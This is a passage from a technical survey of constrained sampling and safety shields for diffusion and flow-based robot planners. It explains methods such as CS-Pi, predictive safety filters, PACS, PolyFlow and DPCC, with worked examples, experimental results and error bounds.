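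The first operation is itself a constrained sampling problem, so the practical algorithm instead uses an optimiser to adjust the noisy sample until its clean estimate satisfies the constraint. It then adds noise to that estimate and repeats both steps M times at each noise level. The resulting error includes a part that shrinks exponentially as M grows and a bias that repetition does not remove. The bias is small only if the reachable safe plans lie close together.

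The one-number example shows the source of the bias. For the noisy sample at 0 and the narrow obstacle, the optimiser stops when the clean estimate reaches the edge at −0.5. Adding noise then gives a sample centred on 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3. The ideal operation would almost always draw a plan near 1 and return a sample centred on 0.6. The added noise can still move the sample to the right in later rounds, but each round starts from the wrong place.

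The experiments with Predict-Project-Renoise covered two-dimensional distributions, a chaotic equation and global weather, but no robots. On the two-dimensional problems, 79.0 percent of its samples met a strict tolerance, compared with 31.6 percent for the next best method. Two competing methods matched the restricted distribution as well or nearly as well, so its advantage there was mainly in feasibility. On the chaotic equation, 82.7 percent of its samples were feasible, and no other method exceeded 1 percent. The method needs a differentiable constraint function, and inequality constraints, such as keeping a minimum distance from an obstacle, remain future work.

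### CS-Pi

CS-Pi, the method of Bhattacharya and colleagues, works with finished plans instead of correcting every noise level. It uses a flow-matching policy, with noise at time 0 and the plan at time 1:

1. Run the policy from pure noise to obtain a plan.
2. Project the plan onto the safe set and measure the distance δ between the two.
3. If δ is within a small tolerance, return the plan as the policy drew it, without the projection.
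4. Otherwise compute n = k/(k + δ) and mix the projected plan with fresh Gaussian noise in the proportions n and 1 − n.
5. Run the unmodified policy on this mixture from time n to time 1, and go back to step 2.

The projected plan only anchors the next draw, so a rough projection may be good enough. Relative to the plan, the noise has a standard deviation of (1 − n)/n = δ/k, where k is a constant set by the user, so a plan far from the safe set receives more noise. The method becomes rejection as k approaches zero, because the noise overwhelms the anchor, and projection as k grows without limit, because the noise vanishes.

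Bhattacharya and colleagues derive the distribution of the next draw for given noise ε:

density ∝ p(τ) exp(−‖τ − c‖² / (2(δ/k)²)), where c = anchor + (δ/k) ε

This is the planner's distribution reweighted by a Gaussian centered on a point near the anchor. The formula assumes that the policy samples randomly from the plans the mixture could become, but a flow model is deterministic.

The table shows the chance that the next draw takes the free right-hand route in the one-number example, when the method starts from an unsafe draw at −1 and uses an exact deterministic flow. A fresh draw from pure noise would take that route with probability 0.10.

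| | Wide obstacle, anchor 0.5 | Narrow obstacle, anchor −0.5 | Narrow obstacle, anchor −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance δ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| k = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| k = 1 | 0.30 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |
| k = 10 | above 0.99 | about 0 | about 0 |

At k = 1, the wide obstacle triples the chance of finding the free route. Its anchor at 0.5 is closer to the right-hand route than to the left-hand one, and the large distance δ adds enough noise for the policy to change routes. The narrow obstacle reduces the chance to at most 0.07, because both of its anchors are closer to the blocked route and the small δ adds little noise, so the policy tends to return to that route. Later draws tend to land slightly closer to the edge at −0.5, which further reduces the noise and lowers the chance to about 0.04.

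A larger k helps with the wide obstacle but makes the narrow one worse. At k = 10, a few rounds bring the plan to the narrow obstacle's edge, where the algorithm accepts it. The policy produced this plan only because the algorithm gave it a starting point that almost forced the result. The distance δ measures how far a plan is from being safe, which may differ greatly from its distance to a plausible safe plan.

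Bhattacharya and colleagues tested a similar situation in two dimensions, with two equally likely routes and a disc blocking one of them. Of 241 draws that landed on the blocked route, CS-Pi moved 85.9 percent to the free one, compared with 92.5 percent for rejection and none for projection. This shows that CS-Pi can change routes even when the obstacle is compact. However, about half of all ordinary draws were already safe, and CS-Pi needed almost as many network evaluations as rejection (282 against 284). Its potential advantage is greater when safe plans are rare and projection moves samples towards them, as with the wide obstacle.

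The same loop can handle preferences by replacing the projection with a step that lowers a cost while staying close to the current plan. If there is also a hard constraint, the algorithm applies the preference step first and the projection second, so the constraint takes priority.

There is no proof that CS-Pi converges. The formula above describes only one round, so it doesn't establish that repeated rounds reach a safe plan, how long they take, or that the returned plans follow q. The algorithm therefore limits the number of rounds, after which it can project the last plan and return the result. Exact projection onto a non-empty safe set guarantees that this plan is safe, but the plan may be implausible. In the simulated arm tests, between 6.7 and 46.9 percent of searches ended this way. A distance δ that stops shrinking is an early sign that the search may fail. In the hardest two-dimensional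 layout, δ fell from 4.1 to 2.9 and then stalled.

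## Shields on the executed action

Rejection and the other methods so far work on plans, but even a safe plan can lead to an unsafe rollout. A shield checks each action just before the robot executes it, so its guarantee applies to the motion itself. The guarantee requires a safe replacement action and a model that predicts where an action leads.

### Shielding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) used shields to keep such an agent safe during and after learning. They compute the shield in advance from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification states the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. The abstraction is a simplified model with finitely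 many states. It must include everything the real environment might do, but may also include things that can't happen.

The computation treats safety as a game. In each round the environment makes any move that the abstraction allows, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks a rule. The winning region contains the states from which the agent can obey the rules forever. To find this region, the algorithm starts with all states that obey the rules and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force the agent out of the set, until no such states remain. The shield then permits exactly the actions that keep the agent in the winning region, whatever the environment does next.

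One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

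A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can correct the agent's choice afterwards. Correcting the choice also works with a policy that has finished training, so it suits a generative planner. If the agent submits a ranked list of actions, the shield executes the first safe one. A generative planner could produce such a list by sampling several plans.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent obeys the specification as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. In their driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one.

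The difficulty for robots is the number of states. If the angle and speed of each joint are each divided into 20 values, a seven-joint arm has 20¹⁴ states, or more than 10¹⁸, before counting obstacles.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids this enumeration by examining only what can happen from the robot's current state. It admits an action only if it can find a complete backup plan for the time afterwards. The filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed solves the following problem at every time step:

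minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), with all states and controls within their limits and x_N in the terminal safe set

Here f is the model of the robot, u_L is the action the learned controller proposes, u₀ is the action the robot will execute, and the remaining controls form the backup plan. The terminal safe set contains states from which a simple, known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For many robots, standing still is such a state. If the proposed action leaves a backup plan available, the solution is u₀ = u_L. Otherwise the filter chooses the action closest to u_L that does.

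If the solver fails to find a new plan at a later step, the filter follows the last plan the solver found to its end, then switches to the known controller.

This version assumes a perfect model. For a model learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger compute a tube around the predicted path that contains the true path with a chosen probability. They then tighten the limits on the predicted path so that the whole tube stays within the original limits, which guarantees safety with the chosen probability. The filter becomes more cautious where the model is less certain.

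### Stopping in front of a wall

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 0.25 metres. The planner always outputs a command to keep the current speed. Every 0.1 seconds, the shield predicts one more step at that speed followed by full braking, and admits the step if the robot would stop before reaching the wall.

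| Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance after another step (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Continue |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Brake |
| 0.21 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.16 | Brake |
| 0.14 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.09 | Brake |
| 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Continue |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Brake |

When the robot is 0.3 metres from the wall, another step would bring it to 0.2 metres. That position is safe, but the robot could no longer stop in time from there, so the shield brakes. It returns control to the planner once the robot is slow enough, and the robot eventually stops 1 centimetre from the wall. A predictive safety filter that changes the action as little as possible would brake more gently. At 0.3 metres, it would decelerate the robot at about 0.95 metres per second squared for one step, which is just enough that the robot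 can still stop in time.

The example shows why a shield needs recursive feasibility, the property that a safe choice now always leaves a safe choice at the next step. A shield that checked only the next position would let the robot continue at full speed to within 0.1 metres of the wall. Every action up to that point would pass the check, but by then no available action could prevent the collision.

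Checking the stopping distance avoids this. The shield allows an action only after finding a braking plan that brings the robot to a stop. At the next step, the robot can still follow the rest of that plan, and once stopped, it can stay still for as long as necessary. If the robot starts with a safe braking plan, it therefore always has one.

This argument depends on the model. If the floor is slippery and the robot brakes at only 1.5 metres per second squared, braking from 0.3 metres away ends in a collision at about 0.3 metres per second. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. Following these solutions leads the system back towards states where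 the original filter works. This helps if the robot has strayed into a safety margin, but not if a collision is already unavoidable.

### Finding backup plans by sampling

A filter may also intervene when it doesn't need to. Around obstacles the search for a backup plan is non-convex, so an optimiser can miss a plan that exists. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, replace the optimiser with random sampling. Their filter works as follows:

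1. Predict the state that the proposed action leads to.
2. Draw N control sequences and simulate each one from that state.
3. If at least one sequence is safe, execute the proposed action and store the safest sequence as the backup.
4. Otherwise, execute the next action of the backup stored earlier.

The filter guarantees safety at all times if the model is exact, every sampled sequence ends in a state that the robot can safely maintain, and the filter finds a backup at the first step. The proof is the same induction as in the wall example. The number of samples doesn't affect safety, since the robot follows its stored backup whenever a search fails.

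The number of samples does affect how often the filter intervenes needlessly. Park and colleagues choose a share ε and a small probability β, and require

N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + 1)

For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 757 samples. With that many, the filter will almost certainly find a safe sequence and let the action pass if more than 10 percent of the sampling distribution consists of safe sequences. The formula comes from a general theorem and is conservative here. The filter intervenes only if all N draws fail, which in this case has a probability below 0.9ᴺ, so 350 samples would be enough.

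The bound describes the sampling distribution, which may cover escape routes poorly. If only one sampled sequence in a million leads through a gap that the robot could easily take, the filter can block the action and still satisfy the bound. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not an absolute measure of how restrictive the filter is.

Their experiment illustrates this. They tested a grid of robot positions among obstacles with two sampling distributions, one that can cover several separate routes and one that concentrates on a single route. With 757 samples, the filter intervened at 4,672 positions with the multi-route distribution and 5,730 with the single-route one. Both satisfied the bound easily, since at most 0.4 percent of new draws were safe at any position where the filter had intervened. In one run, the single-route distribution left the robot stuck short of its goal.

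In a simulated intersection with five vehicles, the filter reduced collisions from 15 in 100 test cases to none. It intervened in 38 percent of cases, including some that would have ended safely without it.

### Shielding every candidate during denoising

If a shield acts only at the end, it may replace most of a plan with braking. Kim, Majd and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding*, therefore also use the shield during denoising. Their planner is not trained on demonstrations. Instead of a learned score, it uses a known model of the vehicle and a cost function. At each denoising step it does the following:

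1. It draws 20,000 candidate control sequences around the current estimate.
2. It simulates each candidate from the vehicle's true starting state. Before every action, it checks that a backup policy, such as braking, could still bring the vehicle safely to rest.
3. If the check fails, it replaces the rest of that candidate with the backup policy.
4. It averages the shielded candidates, giving more weight to those with a low cost, and uses the average to update the estimate.

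Shielding the candidates keeps the planner from wasting any of them on a collision. Their average can still be unsafe, so the planner applies the shield again to the finished plan.

The theorem guarantees that the vehicle stays safe at all future times, not just until the plan ends. It requires an exact model, a known backup policy and a starting state from which that policy can keep the vehicle safe. It also assumes that no collision occurs between consecutive safe time steps.

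Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated parking among 36 obstacles, with 100 trials for each vehicle. A tractor with a trailer is particularly hard to park because it can jackknife when reversing.

| | Cost penalty | Guidance | Shielded candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor-trailer with direct speed control, success | 64% | 51% | 100% |
| Tractor-trailer with direct speed control, violations | 36% | 43% | 0% |
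| Tractor-trailer with limited acceleration, success | 81% | 80% | 98% |
| Tractor-trailer with limited acceleration, violations | 19% | 20% | 0% |

The shielded planner took 0.6 seconds for the first vehicle and 1.6 seconds for the second, which needs longer simulated braking manoeuvres. Projection took 33 minutes on average for a simple car with only 6 obstacles, and more than an hour for both tractor-trailers.

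These results don't show how well the method would preserve learned behaviour, because the planner they tested wasn't learned. With a learned planner, a candidate that ends in emergency braking could be safe but unlike any demonstration.

### Sampling and execution in the same time

Shielding could also become part of sampling if each sampling step were a real movement. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed such a planner, SafeStreamingFlow, in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*. It starts from the robot's current state instead of noise, and its learned velocity field gives the state one moment later, so diffusion time and planning time are the same.

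At each time step, a standard feedback controller computes the control needed to reach the predicted state. A filter then makes the smallest change to this control that satisfies a barrier condition. The control changes the robot's acceleration, so in the discretised model it first affects the position two time steps later, and the condition is written in terms of that later position. A plan with H time steps needs H corrections, whereas applying barrier functions at all K steps of ordinary sampling needs H × K. In the largest maze, this reduces the number of corrections from 98,304 to 384.

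Jang and colleagues prove that the robot remains safe under the model if it starts in a suitable state and the filter finds a solution at every step, but they do not establish recursive feasibility. Unlike the filters that store a braking plan, SafeStreamingFlow has no plan to fall back on if the barrier condition requires more braking than the robot can provide. In the largest maze, the filter occasionally found no solution, and a few rollouts violated the constraint.

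The table compares the planner with and without its filter in other simulated tasks, using 100 rollouts each. The results for the hopping robot are scores instead of success rates.

| | Success or score, no filter | Success or score, filter | Violations, no filter | Violations, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, Budapest track | 77% | 73% | 97% | 20% |
| Racing, Catalunya track | 99% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
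| Warehouse, with feedback | 54% | 51% | 17% | 1% |
| Hopper | 57.4 | 51.4 | not reported | 0% |

On the Budapest track, the planner used its own predicted states instead of measurements of the car's state. Every planned trajectory satisfied the constraint, but the car violated it in 20 percent of rollouts. In the warehouse, feeding the measured state back to the planner reduced violations from 7 to 1 percent.

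On Hopper, SafeDiffuser's plans also satisfied the constraint, but 85 percent of its rollouts violated it. SafeDiffuser took about 1 second per action, compared with 7 milliseconds for SafeStreamingFlow. These results support checking each action as it is executed, although Jang and colleagues have not yet tested their method on a real robot.

### Overrides and unfamiliar states

A shield that works perfectly can still make the robot fail at its task. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* that most demonstrations were recorded without any safety mechanism. If a shield pushes the robot's arm sideways to avoid a person's hand, the robot may end up in a state that no demonstration contains. The policy's next actions are then unpredictable, which can lead to more overrides.

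PACS changes only how fast the robot moves along its intended path. It first turns an action chunk into a smooth trajectory. Then, up to 1,000 times per second, it checks a short stretch of this trajectory followed by a stop on the same path. The check computes all the positions that the robot and a nearby person could reach in that time. If they might collide, the robot carries out the most recent stop that passed the check.

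The policy on the real robot receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs remain familiar when the arm is stationary on a familiar path. The PACS guarantee holds only if there are limits on how fast people can move, on measurement errors and on how far the robot strays from its trajectory. For tasks that involve contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand, PACS limits the impact energy instead of forbidding contact.

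In a sorting task with a real robot arm, a person removed green blocks while the robot put red ones into a box. The robot succeeded in 80 percent of 30 rollouts with PACS and 43 percent with a barrier-function filter. In the recorded paths, the barrier filter often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations. Without a filter, the policy succeeded in 77 percent of rollouts but violated the safety rule in all of them.

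The pattern was the same in three simulated tasks, where average success was 4 percent with the barrier filter and 69 percent with PACS in the mode that forbids contact. The same trajectory controller without braking reached 70 percent, so braking barely reduced success. A different controller without a filter reached 91 percent. Römer and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to errors in converting hand movements into joint movements.

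Ku and Lyu object that emergency braking can be dangerous in dense traffic. Their driving planner, PC-Diffuser, keeps the planned steering and adjusts the speed, but does so during denoising. At each denoising step, it simulates a car following the clean estimate of the trajectory. At every moment of this simulation, it chooses the speed closest to the planned one that satisfies a barrier condition on the distance to other vehicles. It then adds noise to the corrected trajectory and continues denoising, so the model can adapt the rest of the plan to the new speed.

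PC-Diffuser collided in 10 percent of the 68 scenarios on which Ku and Lyu also tested SafeDiffuser. A predictive controller that could also change the steering collided in 79 percent. In one example, that controller swerved into the oncoming lane, while PC-Diffuser waited and then turned. Applying the correction only once, at the end of denoising, raised PC-Diffuser's collision rate to 17 percent. Correcting at every denoising step made PC-Diffuser five times slower than the original planner, at about two plans per second.

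Ku and Lyu prove that a speed satisfying the barrier condition always exists, because a stationary car doesn't approach anything. The proof assumes the car can reach this speed instantly. In the wall example, stopping within one step would require decelerating at 10 metres per second squared, five times what the brakes can provide. The proof also leaves out the movement of other vehicles, which can hit a stationary car. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the remaining collisions, which Ku and Lyu attribute to simulated traffic that sometimes closes in on the car from all sides.

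Another way to reduce overrides is to account for the shield when sampling plans. In *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025) sample a plan and its backup manoeuvre together, favouring pairs in which the backup is valid. In a maze with thickened walls, this reduced the share of time steps with an intervention from 52 to 24 percent and raised the safe success rate from 90 to 94 percent, compared with applying the same shield after sampling. The advantage was larger in two tests where the backup policy could accelerate in only some directions. Success rates were 76 and 88 percent with joint sampling, against 62 and 60 percent without it. Sampling the pairs takes more computation, and the method still needs the shield because it only makes valid pairs more likely.

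Keeping to the planned path works best when the obstacle eventually moves away. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and left stationary ones to future work. In the one-number example, a robot that has chosen the blocked left-hand route would stop safely at the obstacle and stay there. Replanning from that position may not help, because the planner has probably committed to the left. To finish the task, the robot needs a sampler that can find the right-hand route before the robot reaches the obstacle.

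## Which guarantees survive approximation error

Every guarantee so far assumes that some part of the system is exact, such as the solver, the checker or the model of the robot. Real systems approximate all of these. Some of the resulting errors only change which plan the robot receives, but others let an unsafe plan through or cause a safe plan to produce an unsafe rollout. A later section covers errors in perceiving or specifying the constraint itself, which can undermine any guarantee.

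### Error in the learned score

Suppose two deterministic samplers start from the same noise, one with the exact score and one with the learned score. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, bound how far apart they can end:

E‖x̂(T) − x*(T)‖ ≤ √(∫₀ᵀ A(t)² Lₛ(t)² dt) · √(∫₀ᵀ κ(t)² dt), with A(t) = exp(∫ₜᵀ L̃(r) dr)

Here x̂ and x* are the samples generated with the learned and the exact score, and sampling runs from t = 0 to T. The learned score is wrong by at most κ(t), and Lₛ limits how strongly the score affects the sample's velocity. L̃ limits how quickly two nearby samples can separate, so A(t) is the most that an error made at time t can grow by time T. The proof tracks the gap between x̂ and x*, which widens at a rate of at most L̃ times its current size plus Lₛκ(t).

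With T = 1, Lₛ = 1 and L̃ = 5 throughout, a score error of 0.01 can grow to move the finished sample by up to 0.47. In the one-number example, such growth occurs near the dividing line between the two routes. An exact deterministic sampler that starts from standard Gaussian noise turns a starting value of 1.27 into a plan at about −0.72 and 1.29 into a plan at about 0.78, so a tiny score error near this line can switch the plan to the other route.

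Approximation error in the learned planner does not affect the safety of a plan that the sampler projects or checks at the end. An exact projection always returns a safe plan, and an exact checker rejects every unsafe one. Rejection still samples correctly from the learned planner's distribution restricted to safe plans, but the error can make this distribution differ from that of the demonstrators' safe behaviour. The error can also make rejection slower. If it lowers the probability of the safe right-hand route from 0.10 to 0.05, the average number of draws needed for an accepted plan rises from 10 to 20.

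Cao and colleagues derived their bound to justify averaging the scores of two trained policies, whose errors can partly cancel. The bound contains no constraint, so it can't certify safety. It is also hard to apply to constrained sampling. One version requires a limit on the score error at every possible sample, which training doesn't provide. Another requires a limit only on the average error along the exact sampler's paths, but projection and barrier functions push samples off those paths, into regions where the network may have had little training data.

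### Finite sampling steps

A flow model defines a continuous motion, but the sampler approximates it in a limited number of steps. *PolyFlow* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses separately how this approximation affects the distribution and safety. Unlike most methods in this report, PolyFlow builds the constraint into the network, so it requires training a new model.

Let Wₜ be the distance between the intended and the actual distribution after t steps, measured by how far samples would have to move to turn one into the other. The theorem states

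Wₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + L) Wₜ + Eₜ

where L limits how much the update differs between nearby samples. Eₜ is the typical difference between the update that leads to one particular demonstration and the average update that the network learns. Even perfect training leaves this term, because the training lines to different demonstrations cross. The distribution can therefore drift further from its target with each step.

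Safety doesn't depend on this bound. At each step, the network outputs a direction and a number γ between 0 and 1. PolyFlow follows the direction from the current sample xₜ to the point z where it meets the edge of the safe set, and then moves part of the way:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γ (z − xₜ)

If the safe set is convex and xₜ is safe, every point between xₜ and z is safe too. Suppose the safe offsets run from 0.5 to 2 and the sample is at 1.5. If the network outputs left and γ = 0.4, then z = 0.5 and the sample moves to 1.1. A badly trained network might output the wrong direction or distance, but the sample would still stay between 0.5 and 2.

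This argument requires a safe starting sample and a safe set that is a polytope, a bounded convex shape with flat faces. PolyFlow meets the first requirement by starting inside the largest ball that fits in the polytope. The narrow obstacle fails the second because the safe offsets lie on both sides of it and so don't form a convex set. For a maze, Ma and colleagues divide the free space into a sequence of convex corridors. The choice of corridors, rather than the network, then determines which way the path goes around an obstacle.

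In the maze tests, all of PolyFlow's plans were safe, compared with 76.5 percent for an unconstrained flow model. PolyFlow also remained safe in an ablation with only two sampling steps. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, all of PolyFlow's plans met the added limits on the robot's actions, while none of the unconstrained plans did. But by a combined measure, the distribution of PolyFlow's plans was 5.3 times as far from the expert data as that of the unconstrained plans. Three other constrained methods scored between 3.1 and 4.3 on this measure.

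Barrier functions are more sensitive to the number of sampling steps. When Ma and colleagues cut sampling in the maze to 10 steps, the share of safe plans fell from 96.5 to 53 percent for a flow-matching method with barrier functions, and from 94.5 percent to zero for the time-varying variant of SafeDiffuser. SafeDiffuser's robust variant stayed at 98 to 99 percent.

A newer barrier method shows how finite steps can undermine a theorem. Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2026), in *SAD-Flower*, add a correction to the flow's velocity and require

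dh/dt ≥ −φ(t) h, with φ(t) = c/(1 − t)²

where h is the distance to the edge of the safe set, counted as negative outside it. Because φ grows without limit as t approaches 1, any shortfall vanishes by the end of continuous sampling. A sampler with steps of length Δ enforces only

h_new ≥ (1 − φ(t)Δ) h

to first order. With c = 0.5 and 100 equal steps, φΔ exceeds 1 in the last seven steps and reaches 50 in the final one. At that point, a sample 0.01 inside the safe set could move 0.49 outside without breaking the condition. The learned velocity would rarely push it that far, and Huang and colleagues found no safety violations at any number of steps they tested, including 25. The theorem doesn't cover these finite steps, however, so the finished plan still needs a check.

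### Optimising only part of the sampling process

Some methods choose their corrections by optimisation, but optimising all the sampling steps together takes too much computation. Khalafi, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *ConicFlow*, analyse what is lost by looking only a few steps ahead. Their full problem is to find the correction u that minimises

∫₀¹ ‖u(t)‖² / (2λ) dt − r(x₁), subject to h(x₁) ≤ 0

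where x₁ is the finished sample, r is a reward and λ sets how freely the method may depart from the learned flow. In this problem, h is positive when the sample violates the constraint. Like DiRecT, ConicFlow uses model predictive control, but it optimises H of the N sampling steps at a time instead of one. In one version, it predicts the finished sample by following the unmodified flow from the end of those H steps, and applies the reward and the constraint to this prediction.

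If ConicFlow solves each of these smaller problems exactly, its total cost J exceeds the lowest possible cost J* by at most

J − J* ≤ C (N − H)/N, with C = ½ κ² G² λ

Here κ limits how much the flow amplifies a disturbance, and G combines the sensitivities of the reward and the constraint. Looking 10 steps ahead out of 100 leaves 90 percent of C, so the bound is informative for short horizons only if C is small. The loss affects the reward and closeness to the learned flow. The last problem still imposes the constraint on the finished sample, so a short horizon does not by itself make the sample unsafe.

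Stopping the solver early can leave the constraint violated. ConicFlow handles the constraint with Lagrange multipliers, and after K updates per problem the final violation is at most a constant divided by √K. Making this bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many updates, and no finite number of updates brings it to zero.

These bounds require a concave reward, convex constraints, a plan that satisfies the constraints with room to spare, and an affine flow, whose velocity is a linear function of the sample plus a constant. These requirements exclude the situations in which constrained planning is hardest. An affine flow turns Gaussian noise into another Gaussian, which has only one peak, so it can't represent a planner that goes left in some demonstrations and right in others. The convexity requirement rules out obstacle avoidance, because the space around an obstacle isn't convex.

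Khalafi and colleagues tested ConicFlow on two-dimensional data and image editing, but not on robots. In one test, edited images had to reach a minimum score from a neural network, a constraint that doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Nearly all of ConicFlow's images reached that score, while HardFlow's success rate fell as the required score rose. ConicFlow also needed up to 20 times less correction. These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

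### Solver failures and gaps between checks

Tightening the constraint slightly compensates for a solver's numerical tolerance. If the solver might stop at an unsafe plan, the system has to check the returned plan and treat a failed check as a failed search. The safety of an accepted plan then depends only on the checker, and checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one. With a poor solver, the robot needs its fallback more often.

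The solver's problem sometimes has no solution, so many implementations add slack variables, which allow constraint violations but penalize them. The solver then always returns an answer, but that answer is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Ma and colleagues report that the barrier-based planners in their maze often needed slack variables as the number of constraints grew.

SAD-Flower's theorem assumes that its quadratic program has a solution throughout the corrected part of sampling. The program must keep the planned states safe, keep the actions within the robot's limits, and make each state follow from the one before according to the dynamics model. Huang and colleagues argue that conflicts between these conditions affect only isolated plans, and their program had a solution in every experiment. But if the robot is already too close to a wall to stop in time, every plan that reaches far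 enough ahead must break at least one condition, so the assumption fails for all of them.

A plan can also be safe at every moment tested and unsafe in between. If a robot moves at no more than v and the checks are Δt apart, the robot is never more than vΔt/2 from a tested position. At 1 metre per second with checks every 0.1 seconds, an extra clearance of 5 centimetres is enough. Testing the straight lines between positions as well reduces the clearance needed. If the acceleration is at most a, the true path departs from each line by at most aΔt²/8, which is 2.5 millimetres for the same checks and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

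### How errors in the dynamics model grow

Suppose a dynamics model predicts the next state with an error of at most e, and that two states a distance d apart lead to predictions at most Ld apart. Let dₖ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after k steps with the same actions. The model adds an error of at most e at each step and can magnify the existing distance by a factor of L:

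dₖ₊₁ ≤ L dₖ + e

If the prediction starts from the true state, d₀ is zero. The distance is then at most e after one step, e(1 + L) after two and e(1 + L + L²) after three. Adding up the terms for H steps gives

d_H ≤ e (L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or eH if L = 1. The table shows the bound for an error of 0.01 metres per step.

| L | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 m | 0.04 m | 0.09 m |
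| 1.0 | 0.01 m | 0.05 m | 0.20 m |
| 1.1 | 0.01 m | 0.06 m | 0.57 m |
| 1.2 | 0.01 m | 0.07 m | 1.87 m |

This bound assumes the worst case, in which every error points in the most harmful direction. Errors that partly cancel lead to a much smaller distance. The bound also requires a finite L, which may not exist when a foot or gripper makes contact and the motion changes abruptly.

A limit on the robot's planned actions still holds during execution, because the robot executes those actions. PolyFlow's guarantee for HalfCheetah, which limits actions, therefore holds for the commands in the rollout. In the tasks where PolyFlow limited the planned states, Ma and colleagues note that small violations can occur during execution.

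### Safety margins

A margin absorbs model error by keeping the plan away from the edge of the safe set. Huang and colleagues apply the growth bound to SAD-Flower. If the true state may be up to ξ from the planned one, the barrier condition has to hold for h − ξ instead of h:

dh/dt ≥ −φ(t) (h − ξ)

Another term accounts for any difference between the barrier's gradient at the planned state and at the true state. The published formula subtracts the margin terms, which would loosen the condition. The minus sign is probably a misprint for a plus sign, since a safety margin should tighten the condition.

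If the robot follows a 20-step plan without correction, the example with L = 1.1 requires a margin of 0.57 metres at the last step. A corridor 1 metre wide would then have no permitted positions, because the margins from its two walls overlap.

Frequent replanning allows a much smaller margin. *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig, 2024) introduces DPCC, which projects the plan at every denoising step onto plans that satisfy both the constraints and a dynamics model. The robot carries out one action, measures its state and plans again, so each plan starts from the true state and only the error of a single step matters. DPCC requires every planned state to stay at least γ inside the safe set, where γ is an upper bound on that error. The next true state lies within γ of the planned one, so it is safe, and the same argument applies at the following step.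 A robot that carries out five actions before replanning would need a margin that covers the error accumulated over five steps.

The theorem assumes that DPCC finds a plan within the tightened constraints every time. It does not establish recursive feasibility, which a shield provides by storing a braking plan.

Römer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to move its gripper past six obstacles and added forbidden areas. The table shows the safe success rate with and without a margin of 0.025. Without any constraint method, the rate was 7 percent.

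| | No margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 9% | 13% |
| Projection at every step, without a dynamics model | 7% | 7% |
| Projection of the finished plan, with a dynamics model | 32% | 96% |
| DPCC | 49% | 98% |

Here the margin made more difference than the timing of the projections. It also didn't appear to delay reaching the goal, which took DPCC 69 steps on average with the margin and 76 without it. The dynamics model didn't have to be very accurate. The rate was still 95 percent when the model assumed a time step twice as long as the real one, but it fell to 77 percent at four times as long.

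A margin reduces performance more when the task requires operating close to the limit. SAD-Flower limited the height of the robot's torso in its Hopper tests. Lowering the limit from 1.6 to 1.4, which is equivalent to adding a margin of 0.2, reduced the reward from 0.93 to 0.26. Lowering it to 1.25 reduced the reward to 0.17.

The Hopper experiments also tested less accurate dynamics models. SAD-Flower's plans remained safe when its model was trained on 1 percent of the data, but violations appeared at 0.1 percent. These results are for the plans, so they don't show whether a margin would have kept the rollouts safe.

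### Guarantees from calibration data

A margin needs a limit on the error, and engineers can rarely prove one for a real robot. Conformal prediction estimates it from data, in exchange for a guarantee that holds only with a chosen probability. Engineers record n calibration rollouts and compute a score for each, such as the largest distance between the robot's planned and actual positions. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

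k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted probability of failure and the brackets mean rounding up. This score, q, is the conformal quantile. The score of a new rollout is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. If every plan keeps a distance of at least q from the obstacles, the rollout is then safe with at least that probability.

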